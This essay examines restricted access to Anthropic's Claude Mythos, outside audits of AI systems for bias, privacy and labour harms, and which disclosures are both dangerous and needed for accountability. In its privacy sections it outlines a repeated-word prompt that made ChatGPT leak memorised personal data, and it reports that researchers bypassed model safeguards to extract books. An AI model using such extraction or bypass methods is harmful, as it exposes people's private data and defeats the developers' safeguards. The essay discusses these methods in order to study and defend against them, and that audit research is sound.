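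Anthropic chose to restrict the model, although the system card states that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing catastrophic risk, did not require it. The model's biological knowledge was not the main reason for the restriction. Anthropic judged, with substantial uncertainty, that catastrophic risk from new chemical or biological weapons would stay low even with a general release.

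*What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* (Urwin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that members of a private online group gained access to Mythos on launch day through one of Anthropic's outside vendors, using the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor. Anthropic said it had no evidence that they had gone beyond the vendor's systems.

By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It expected many other developers to have equally capable models within six to twelve months, and some might release theirs without safeguards, so there was a rough limit on how long withholding could help.

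In the same announcement, on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for the general public. Urwin explains that when a request touches on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The same happens when someone seems to be using Fable's answers to train another model. This restriction protects Anthropic's business at least as much as the public.

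Anthropic had said in June that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards seem to give up some precision for strength. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found that they sent a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions to the older model.

On 12 June Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for vetted users, after the US government issued an export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic later restored them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable with its safeguards, while security teams and life scientists must apply to a verification programme to use Mythos.

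### How good was Mythos at hacking?

For two months, almost nobody outside Project Glasswing could check Anthropic's claims. Mashable reported that Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, named three missing facts: how often the model raised false alarms, how it compared with existing security tools, and how much checking people had done by hand. She said that refusing even a limited release for independent evaluation "obscures experts' abilities to independently validate" the claims. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, by the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer, adds that the cybersecurity chapter of the system card does not count the new flaws or break them down by severity. The claim of thousands of flaws appeared only in the launch announcements.

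Anthropic later answered some of this with published figures. As Ottenheimer relays them, the model had reported 23,019 flaws, and people had checked 1,752 of these and found 90.6 per cent to be real. That is a good rate, but it may not hold for the other 21,000 or so, because people checked only flaws from the group the model had rated most serious. Anthropic had disclosed 530 flaws, and only 75 had patches, so defenders had not yet made much use of their head start.

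*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave early independent evidence of the model's abilities. The institute, which had access before most people, found the model significantly better than earlier ones at simulated attacks with many steps. Scientific American reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level tasks, none of which any model could do before April 2025. However, the test systems had almost no defences. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the result to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. He called the model "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology said many of his colleagues thought it was roughly what they had expected.

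The most thorough outside review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), came two months after the launch from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, because an attacker needs both. It combined about fifteen tests into a single index, and most of them measure how well a model can write an exploit. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

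Some sceptics had said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI found that part of the confusion came from tests run on an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners had a much stronger version. When a model is public, anyone can settle that kind of dispute in an afternoon by rerunning the test.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. The security company AISLE claimed that some small public models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a code library that other AI tools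 had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was probably better at finding flaws because it raised fewer false alarms and ranked flaws better by severity.

The marginal risk of a general release in April therefore came mainly from exploitation. Attackers could already find flaws with other tools, but turning them into working attacks was much harder without Mythos. If rivals kept to the trend, they would have caught up after about seven months, which fits Anthropic's estimate of six to twelve. That is long enough to help defenders who are ready to act. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 flaws that an early version of the model had found. Epoch AI thought wide availability would force everyone to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

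Several commentators supported the restriction without waiting for such a review. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he thought the caution was justified here because respected security engineers had begun describing a surge of good bug reports written by AI. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, said he was taking Anthropic's word for it. He reasoned that the company had shown real bugs and won the cooperation of the biggest technology firms, and that a false claim would soon backfire. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, called on governments to treat the model as an urgent national security risk.

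On balance, the restriction on Claude Mythos looks better founded than the one on GPT-2. Anthropic could say which step in an attack the model supplied, and later tests largely supported that claim. Defenders also had useful work to do during the delay, although nobody can say whether the restriction prevented an attack.

### Who was let in, and what they could look for

Almost all the organisations Anthropic first gave access to Mythos were there to secure software. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, describe this group as twelve large companies, mostly in technology, and about 40 other organisations. They found no AI accountability groups, civil society groups or labour unions among them. Scorah and Petras run an alliance of such groups, so they have an interest in the matter. They accept that a cybersecurity problem calls for cybersecurity experts,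 but argue that the model's abilities could also affect elections and jobs.

Inviting such groups would not have been enough, because the terms allowed only cybersecurity work. A partner that ran Gao and colleagues' hiring test on Mythos Preview would have broken those terms. Until May, confidentiality agreements also stopped partners from sharing what they learned about cyber threats. Anthropic then told them they could warn others, including smaller companies with the same weaknesses. Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government bodies. The areas it lists for them are cybersecurity, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The list does not include bias, privacy or labour.

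OpenAI had at least chosen one of its four partners to study bias. But like Anthropic, it picked the partners itself, and evaluators chosen by a developer may hesitate to publish unflattering findings for fear of losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report that looked back at GPT-2, suggested that a neutral board should decide who gets early access.

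For everyone else, the system card was the only source on these subjects. Anthropic tested for bias but put the results in an appendix because it considered them less relevant to a model with so few users. One test used questions that tempt a model to answer from a stereotype. Mythos Preview correctly answered every time that a question did not contain enough information, but when the information was there it got 84.6 per cent right, compared with 90.9 per cent for Opus 4.6. Its bias score was also further from zero than Opus 4.6's. In a test of political even-handedness it scored 94.5 per cent, slightly below Opus 4.6's 97.4. Anthropic published these results even though some were worse than Opus 4.6's, but they come from standard tests and do not show how the model would treat job applicants or hospital patients.

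The card has less on labour and privacy. It says that the platforms supplying people to rate and test the model's answers all share Anthropic's belief in fair pay and safe workplaces, but it gives no wages, worker numbers or locations. It has no section on privacy. It describes the training data only as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, other datasets and machine-written text, and says that Anthropic's web crawler does not enter pages that require a password. The missing details about pay and personal data would not help anyone attack a computer, so the danger that kept the model from the public does not explain their absence, and the card gives no reason for it.

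The restriction limited present harms as well as research into them. Its terms forbade employers from using Mythos Preview to screen applicants, and landlords and insurers from using it to judge people. A biased model does the public little harm if nobody uses it on them, so outsiders' inability to test the model mattered less during those two months than it might seem. It would have mattered much more if Anthropic had sold the model widely while still refusing to let anyone test it.

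In June, Fable 5 gave ordinary customers access to a model of the Mythos class, and outsiders could now test it by putting questions to it. They have only black-box access, whereas OpenAI's final release gave them GPT-2's weights. The safeguards also complicate testing, because Opus 4.8 may answer some of the questions put to Fable 5. A researcher who wants to know whether Fable 5 gives worse medical advice to some patients would have to separate the two models' answers before drawing any conclusion. The safeguards also reduce users' privacy. Mowshowitz notes that people who use Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

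## How outsiders have found bias, privacy violations and harm to workers

Most outsiders have only black-box access to Fable 5. That kind of access was enough for one of the best-known findings of bias in AI, but other discoveries required court records, a vendor's files, an open list of training images, or workers willing to talk.

### Face recognition and criminal risk scores

For *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, the Chinese company Megvii and IBM that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and grouped the faces by sex and skin type. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men, but about 20.8, 34.5 and 34.7 per cent of the darker-skinned women.

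Buolamwini and Gebru had only black-box access to the programs they tested. They had to supply their own photographs, because lighter-skinned faces made up most of the standard test sets and a program could score well on those sets while failing on darker-skinned women. They could measure the failure but could not trace its cause.

*Machine Bias* (2016), an article by the American investigative newsroom ProPublica, used public records to examine COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe kept the formula secret, and the reporters never saw it. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and looked up who had faced new charges within two years. Among those who had not, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of the Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of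 the White ones.

Northpointe replied that its scores were fair because a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and White defendants. Both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 people each, 70 per cent of those rated high risk reoffend, as do 30 per cent of those rated low risk. If the program rates 750 people in the first group as high risk, it wrongly gives that rating to 225 of the 400 who do not reoffend (56 per cent). If it rates only 250 people in the second group as high risk, it wrongly gives that rating to 75 of the 600 who do not reoffend (12.5 per cent). A rating means the same thing in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are far more likely to be rated high risk in the first. The formula would not have shown which kind of equality a court should want, but the outcome records at least let both sides argue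 from the same figures.

### Hiring

Gao and colleagues also needed little more than an account, since they reached their fourteen language models through commercial services. Besides race, they tested thirteen of the models for bias by sex. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while ten of the other twelve significantly favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Of two Llama models from Meta, the smaller favoured Black names by 3.01 points and the larger showed no significant racial gap, so an audit of one model is weak evidence about another from the same company.

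*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, distinguishes how a hiring tool behaves from what the whole hiring process does to applicants. It also cites earlier research that found gaps between vendors' claims about preventing discrimination and the evidence they gave. Outsiders usually need the vendor's own records to check such claims.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used data provided by the vendor pymetrics on about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought, and a model then recommended some of them. Those it did not recommend were unlikely to get any further.

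US guidelines treat a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is too large to be due to chance. The guidelines apply to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues tested pymetrics' recommendations job by job, 10.62 per cent of the positions they could test failed for Black applicants, and those positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. Recommending Black applicants for those jobs at the same rate as the most successful group would have meant 11,513 more recommendations. These failures don't show up when all the applications are pooled. Pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White ones overall, a ratio of 0.90, which passes, and its own researchers had published a similar result.

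Nobody could have found this from the vendor's published averages, or by sending invented applicants to a chatbot. The data also let Bommasani and colleagues follow the same person from one employer to another. About 4 per cent of people who applied for ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than we would expect if the ten decisions were independent. An applicant turned down by ten companies cannot know that one vendor scored her for all ten.

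Even with this access, Bommasani and colleagues did not know the race of about 60 per cent of applicants, who had not reported it. They left out any position with fewer than 30 applicants known to belong to the group being tested. They could therefore test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for bias against Black applicants, and probably undercounted the failures. The agreement with pymetrics protected the company's proprietary information but gave it no power to edit or veto the results.

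### What an audit of 500 pairs would miss

Small samples limit tests of language models too. When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on 24,024 pairs of applicants, the model gave both applicants the same answer in 94 per cent of pairs, so only the other 1,396 provided evidence about bias. In those, it chose only the White applicant 953 times and only the Black applicant 443 times.

Gao and colleagues used a standard test for data of this kind. An auditor takes the two counts, *b* and *c*, calculates (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*), and calls the gap statistically significant if the result is above 3.84. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time if the model favoured neither group. For GPT-3.5-turbo the result is about 186.

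Suppose a developer lets an outside auditor run only 500 pairs on the same model. The auditor should expect about 29 pairs with different answers, split roughly 20 to 9. The test gives (11 − 1)² / 29, or about 3.4, so she cannot report a significant gap even though the model is as biased as before. With 1,000 pairs, she should expect a split of about 40 to 18, which gives about 7.6, well above the threshold for significance. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs required.

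She could learn more from the 500 pairs if she could see the probability the model gave to "yes", and not just its final answer. She could then compare the two applicants even in pairs where both got an interview. But she would still be testing the model alone. If the employer's product adds its own instructions, or shows recruiters only the top fifty applicants, she needs access to that product or its records.

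*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as this kind of hypothesis test. An auditor who finds no significant gap in 500 pairs has therefore not shown that the model is fair, but a developer may well cite her result as proof that it is.

### Personal data in ChatGPT's training text

Language models memorise parts of their training text and sometimes repeat them word for word. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT for this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They first used a method that had worked on other models, and ChatGPT looked safe because only 0.02 per cent of its output matched known web text. But when they asked it to repeat a single word over and over, it eventually drifted into unrelated text, some of which came straight from its training data.

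"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" (2023) describes how researchers spent $200 querying ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training data. They also checked 15,000 of its outputs for personal information such as email addresses, phone numbers and birthdays, and found that 16.9 per cent contained personal information the model had memorised. One output reproduced a person's whole email signature.

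Extracting the text took only black-box access, but proving that it came from the training data was harder, because ChatGPT can invent a convincing phone number and OpenAI had not published the data. Nasr and colleagues therefore combined several public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte archive and searched it for exact matches. When they searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 online, compared with 70 in the archive. Without the large datasets that others had published, they could have proved much less about OpenAI's closed one.

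The researchers followed the coordinated disclosure procedure from computer security, telling OpenAI at the end of August 2023 and publishing 90 days later. Their method was specific to that model, and a company can block it fairly easily, but doing so does not remove the personal data from the weights.

In 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether they could extract books from four commercial models, and they reported the results in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They extracted 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 4 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gemini and xAI's Grok 3 complied with the request, but the researchers had to bypass the safeguards of the other two. They extracted far less of most other books, and they warn against using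 the figures to rank the models. Such tests may break a company's terms of use, so legal protection matters to the researchers who run them.

The researchers told the four companies in September 2025, and after 90 days their method still worked on some of the systems. Memorisation was easier to prove than in the ChatGPT study because they owned the books and could compare the texts. It is harder to check for someone who fears that a model has memorised her medical records. She can search for passages she already has, but if nothing comes out, she can't tell whether the model wasn't trained on her records or she asked in the wrong way.

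### Open lists of training images

Auditors can avoid this guesswork by examining the training data directly. The German non-profit LAION published huge lists of image web addresses and captions, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Anyone could download the lists and check them. In 2021 Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe examined an early list of 400 million images and found pornography, depictions of rape, and racist stereotypes. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the much larger LAION-5B contained more than 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse. He matched entries against databases of known abuse images, so he did not need to look at the pictures. Casper and colleagues cite both audits as evidence of what access to data makes possible.

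In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched for personal documents in CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion images and captions drawn from the same web archive as LAION-5B. They downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of it and looked for several kinds of document. They found credit cards, passports and children's birth certificates, among other things.

People had to do much of this work by hand, as the search for résumés shows. Software picked out 3,770 possible résumés, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Hong and colleagues discarded the fake and illegible ones, leaving 805, and matched 168 of these to real people through LinkedIn profiles, news articles and other sites. From that they estimated that the whole collection held between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. Some disclosed a disability or the birth dates of the person's children.

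CommonPool's makers had tried to protect privacy by blurring faces automatically. Hong and colleagues estimated that the software had missed at least 100 million faces. They could check this only because the makers had published the list and the positions of the faces the software had found. Openness also created a privacy risk. LAION had offered a search tool so that people could find their own pictures, but others could use it to gather information about them.

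### Data labellers in Kenya

None of these methods would show what data labellers earn. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo of *Time* reported that OpenAI had relied on workers in Kenya to help build a filter that would keep abusive text out of ChatGPT. The workers, employed by a contractor called Sama, read and labelled descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour.

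Perrigo had hundreds of pages of internal documents from the two companies, including payslips, and had interviewed four of the workers. The documents established the pay, but only the workers could describe how the work affected them, and all four said it had left them with mental scars. They spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. The workers said Sama expected them to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. An outsider would need Sama's production records to determine which account was right.

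Later evidence about Sama came from a lawsuit in Nairobi against Sama and Meta, the owner of Facebook. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported on medical assessments filed in the case, in which a doctor had diagnosed more than 140 former moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. They had reviewed Facebook posts rather than text for a chatbot, and people who sue an employer may be worse affected than their colleagues. But they had worked for the same contractor on similar material, and the diagnoses are stronger evidence than four anonymous interviews.

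### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who sees only a system's answers cannot test the model separately from the filters around it. The system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its internal reasoning is biased. Nor can she rely on a language model to explain its decision, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached it. If she does find a fault, she can give the developer examples of it to train on, but this may hide the symptom without fixing the cause.

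An auditor who has a model's weights can search systematically for inputs that make it fail. She can also retrain it briefly to see whether safety training removed a harmful ability or only suppressed it. The ChatGPT study supports this part of the argument, because a standard black-box test had made the model look far more private than it was.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested the general claim experimentally. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied each probe's access to a model's inner workings, the amount of data it could collect from the model, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power.

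The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models to do this. With a reasonably large probe, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access to the inner workings reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor can calculate the gap from a model's outputs. It also fits earlier audits, in which Buolamwini and Gebru needed better photographs and Gao and colleagues needed thousands of pairs.

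The second task was to catch a developer who cheats by reporting the model's answer to a different question. Given only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. It did better with the raw score behind the prediction, and better still with access to the internal layers. So an auditor can replace access with data only if she can trust that the answers come from the system the public uses. Researchers who buy an ordinary account have some protection against this kind of cheating, because the developer may not know they are auditors.

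The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Probes given one internal layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than probes given no layers and 3,000 transcripts, averaging 0.92 and 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With full access, probes scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but averaged only 0.67 on new kinds, and for some of these, more access made them worse.

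These results narrow Casper and colleagues' claim without refuting it. Black-box testing alone can often show that a model treats two groups differently, and, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes, it carries less risk than stronger access. Outsiders need more than that to rule out hidden faults, catch a dishonest developer or explain where a bias came from. The fairness experiment also used only tiny models, with five inputs each, and its probes had only to measure a gap, not explain it. Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to training data, internal documents or records of real use, although they suggest that others could. Hong, Perrigo and Bommasani relied on such sources, which neither the weights nor a million queries would have replaced.

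### When disclosure led to a remedy

Finding a harm does not oblige anyone to repair it. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that transparency achieves little when nobody has the power to act on what it reveals. They add that people can see inside a system without understanding it, and that an organisation can hide important information by disclosing too much. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) argues that accountability in government requires someone who is entitled to the information and someone who can impose a sanction. These might be different parties, such as an auditor who is entitled to the information and a regulator who can impose the sanction.

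*Gender Shades* led Microsoft, IBM and Megvii to release new versions of their programs within months, without any regulator's involvement. When Buolamwini repeated the test with the researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji, each program's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31.4 per cent of them. The publicity probably made the difference, because if the whole industry had been improving, Amazon's program should have improved too. The three companies also had customers who could go elsewhere and a fault that retraining could fix.

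Two months after ProPublica's article, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Eric Loomis, who had argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS score because Northpointe would not reveal how it had calculated it. The court allowed judges to keep using the program as long as they received written warnings about its limits.

Applicants rejected by pymetrics's models are even further from a remedy. Under US law, failing the four-fifths test can start an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether a less discriminatory method would have served the employers equally well, which often matters in such cases. Their paper reports results by occupation, so a rejected applicant cannot look up the employer that rejected her. It also appeared in 2026, more than three years after the last application in the data and nearly four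 years after another company bought pymetrics. A 2025 executive order has also put the legal theory behind such claims in doubt.

A law that requires disclosure doesn't necessarily help. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but according to Bommasani and colleagues, employers have used their discretion to decide that the law does not cover them. The city's official example also appears to pool applications from different jobs and employers, which is how pymetrics passed.

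Exposing a harmful practice sometimes ends it without compensating the people harmed. Sama cancelled its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early and in the same month that *Time* published an earlier investigation, into Sama's work for Facebook. Some labellers lost their jobs, and others moved to lower-paid work.

LAION took its list offline in December 2023 after Thiel's report and published a new version in August 2024 without the links he and others had identified. This corrected the list, but not the copies people had already downloaded or the models they had trained. When one person found her medical records in the list, a member of LAION told her that the website hosting them was responsible, since LAION's curators "are not hosting any of these images".

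LAION, CommonPool's makers and pymetrics drew criticism because they had let outsiders examine their work. Developers that published no list of their training data escaped this scrutiny, even if their data came from the same parts of the web. Hong and colleagues worry that audits like theirs will encourage companies to disclose less for fear of lawsuits, and Bommasani and colleagues think their study may discourage other vendors from sharing data. They therefore want legislators to consider requiring companies to give researchers access, as the European Union has done for the largest online platforms. As long as access is voluntary, a vendor that suspects its models are biased has good reason to refuse it.

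## Which information is both dangerous and needed for accountability

When a developer refuses access by claiming that the material could help someone cause a catastrophe, outsiders can check that claim item by item. Secrecy for safety conflicts with outside accountability only when outsiders need a fact to find a present harm and the same fact would help an attacker. Many facts meet only one of these conditions, such as the wording of a test question about nerve agents, which wouldn't help someone investigating hiring bias, or a labeller's payslip, which wouldn't help a terrorist.

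The table rates ten kinds of information by their danger and their value for accountability, assuming a model about as capable as the best ones on sale. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured either.

| Information | Help to an attacker | Value in finding present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | High. Whoever holds them can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall a copy. | High. Auditors can look for hidden faults and trace causes. |
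| Model size and design | Low for size. Moderate for a new training method, which could help a well-funded group build its own model. | Low. They reveal little about how the model treats anyone. |
| Sources of the training data | Low. A detailed list could show a saboteur which websites to tamper with. | High. They show whose writing, pictures and records the developer took. |
| The training data itself | Low for most of it, high for a small part, such as pathogen data. | High. Auditors can search it for private records and see which groups it misrepresents. |
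| Labellers' pay and conditions | None. | High. No test of the model would reveal them. |
| Results of bias tests | None. | High. They show what the developer knew. |
| Results of privacy tests | Low for the leak rate, high for a working method of extracting personal data. | High. People cannot otherwise tell whether a model has memorised their data. |
| Weapons-related test questions | High for the most specific ones, which can point to the steps attackers find hard. | Almost none. |
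| Details of safeguards | High for the exact triggers, low for error rates. | Moderate. They show whom the safeguards wrongly refuse or watch. |
| Usage statistics | Low for totals. Raw conversations would expose users. | High. They show whether employers use the model on applicants at all. |

The risk of misuse gives a developer no good reason to withhold labellers' pay, bias results or usage totals. It justifies withholding the more specific weapons questions. People investigating bias or underpaid work don't need those questions, though biosecurity experts who doubt a developer's claims about danger may. Weights, training data, privacy attacks and safeguards are harder cases because information about them can be both dangerous and needed for accountability. Only part of the material on the last three is dangerous, so a developer that withholds all of it goes further than the safety argument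 supports.

### The documents behind a hiring decision

Suppose a lawyer for rejected job applicants hires an auditor to examine a screening product that a vendor has built on a large language model. The auditor would probably ask for these documents:

- The name and version of the model, with the dates of any changes. No misuse concern.
- The vendor's instructions to the model for scoring applications. No misuse concern. Applicants who read them could tailor their résumés, which would annoy employers but kill nobody.
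- Each application with its score, the employer's decision, and the applicant's race, sex and age where known. No misuse concern, though the auditor has to protect the applicants' privacy.
- The cut-off score, or the number of applicants the product shows to recruiters. No misuse concern.
- Every bias test that the vendor or the developer ran, including those the product failed. No misuse concern.
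- The examples the vendor used to retrain the model for hiring. No misuse concern, but again a privacy one.
- Complaints from applicants, and what the vendor did about them. No misuse concern.
- The developer's instructions to its labellers. Some concern, because a few pages may explain how to rate answers about weapons or hacking. The developer can remove those pages without hurting the audit.
- The model's weights. Serious concern if the model is among the most capable.

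The auditor could do most of her work without the weights, since extra queries help more than inside access for measuring a gap between two groups. If the vendor built its product on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, she can get them without asking.

The vendor could still object that the documents contain trade secrets or would help the applicants sue. A court can weigh those objections as concerns about profit and legal liability.

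Some of the documents needed for accountability may not exist. Bengio and colleagues compare twelve developers' safety frameworks, which are their published plans for managing severe risks. Nearly all the frameworks cover biological weapons or cyberattacks, but only Nvidia's and Cohere's list unlawful discrimination. A developer can fully follow its framework without ever testing for hiring bias.

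### Two expert reports on disclosure

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics to advise the state on what to do instead. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept that transparency can conflict with security, privacy and trade secrets. But they "strongly believe" that AI companies have not yet reached the point where they must trade one for another, so companies could disclose more with little or no harm to security, privacy or trade secrets.

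They propose a rule for each kind of conflict. On security, companies can publish general details about a model's risks, especially if other models have already shown the same risks. Anyone who knows of a specific weakness should first warn those who can fix it. On trade secrets, companies lose little by publishing what their competitors already know, and can give more sensitive material to the government if it has good information security. On privacy, they think most of the disclosures they want would reveal no personal information, with possible exceptions for training data and detailed usage records. They would often prioritize disclosure to the public, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups often notice harms first.

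Bommasani and colleagues argue that there is room to improve, citing the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers averaged 34 per cent on training data and 15 per cent on their models' effects in use. These low scores show that companies withhold a lot, but not that the withheld material is harmless. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 a year later is better evidence of room to improve, although IBM does not make the models that worry biosecurity experts most.

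The California report also predates the Mythos-class models, but its rule on security still seems to hold. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) says that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find anywhere else. This is alarming to publish, but it doesn't name a pathogen or a missing step in making a weapon.

Bengio and colleagues are more cautious and recommend no policies. They accept intellectual property, competitive advantage and security as reasons for saying little about training data. Only security serves safety, while the other two serve profit, so a developer that relies on this list still has to say which reason covers which part of its data. They also point out that the secrecy can harm safety. A developer can filter training data to keep a model from learning about biological threats, but outsiders who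 know nothing about the data cannot judge how well this has worked. In this case, investigators of present harms and of catastrophic risks want the same information about training data.

### Weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it on harmful examples until it stops refusing harmful requests. The company that released it cannot see this happening or undo it. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting websites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy. Attackers can also practise on an open-weight model and then use what they learn against similar closed ones.

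Open weights also benefit people worried about present harms. A clinic can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to the developer. Researchers who could not afford to train a large model can examine one, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt it to their languages.

The added risk of publishing a model's weights depends on which other models people can already download. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If so, publishing the weights of a two-year-old model would add little danger, while publishing those of Mythos would add a great deal. A developer can also test how dangerous a model is before deciding whether to publish its weights. When OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it reported that it had retrained them for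 harmful purposes and that they still fell short of its threshold for high-risk abilities. It could then cite evidence that release was reasonably safe, although it had run the test itself.

An auditor has to be able to run experiments on a model's weights, but she can do so on the developer's own computers, so the developer does not need to publish them. The remaining danger is theft, and every additional copy or login gives attackers another target. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers.

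Model weights have the strongest case for secrecy, and the public can mostly do without them as long as somebody independent can examine them. Auditors don't need the weights to be published, so the danger of publishing them doesn't justify a developer's refusal of all outside inspection.

### The full training data

A developer that published all its training data would republish every private document in it. If the data included images of child sexual abuse, the developer would also be distributing those images or telling people where to find them. Publishing training data can therefore cause the same kinds of present harm that it is meant to expose.

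The risk of catastrophic misuse comes from a much smaller part of the data, such as technical material about pathogens. Much of this material may already be public, but gathering it in one place creates an attention hazard. Filtering it out before training makes this worse in one respect, because the developer ends up with a collection, or at least a list, of the documents it considers most dangerous. The developer has good reason to keep that list secret even if it publishes everything else.

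Outsiders can learn a lot without seeing the training data. Bommasani and colleagues want companies to explain how they obtain their data, for example by copying websites, buying it from suppliers or paying people to write it, and they list safety and security among their reasons. An outsider who knows the sources can ask whether they contain abuse images, or whether someone could have planted text to change the model's behaviour. A very exact list could also help someone plant such text, but that is a reason to describe the sources less exactly.

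A description of a dataset can be accurate but too general to show what the data contains. "Public web pages" covers both a recipe site and a forum where patients discuss their illnesses. Hong and colleagues found passports and birth certificates in CommonPool by looking at the images. Its makers did not know about these documents, so no summary they wrote would have mentioned them. To find such material, someone outside the company has to search the data, even if that person cannot take a copy or publish the findings verbatim.

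### Privacy attacks

Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to reveal personal data by asking it to repeat a word. The same method could be used to test a system's privacy or to violate it. They had to explain the method to prove their result to other scientists, and once they had, anyone could try it on a system that was still vulnerable.

The conflict over publishing an attack that extracts memorised personal data from a model is between two groups who both care about privacy, since the attack will not kill a million people. Some people's data would leak sooner if researchers published the method. But if they kept it secret, nobody else would know that the model had memorised the data, and the developer would be under less pressure to prevent it.

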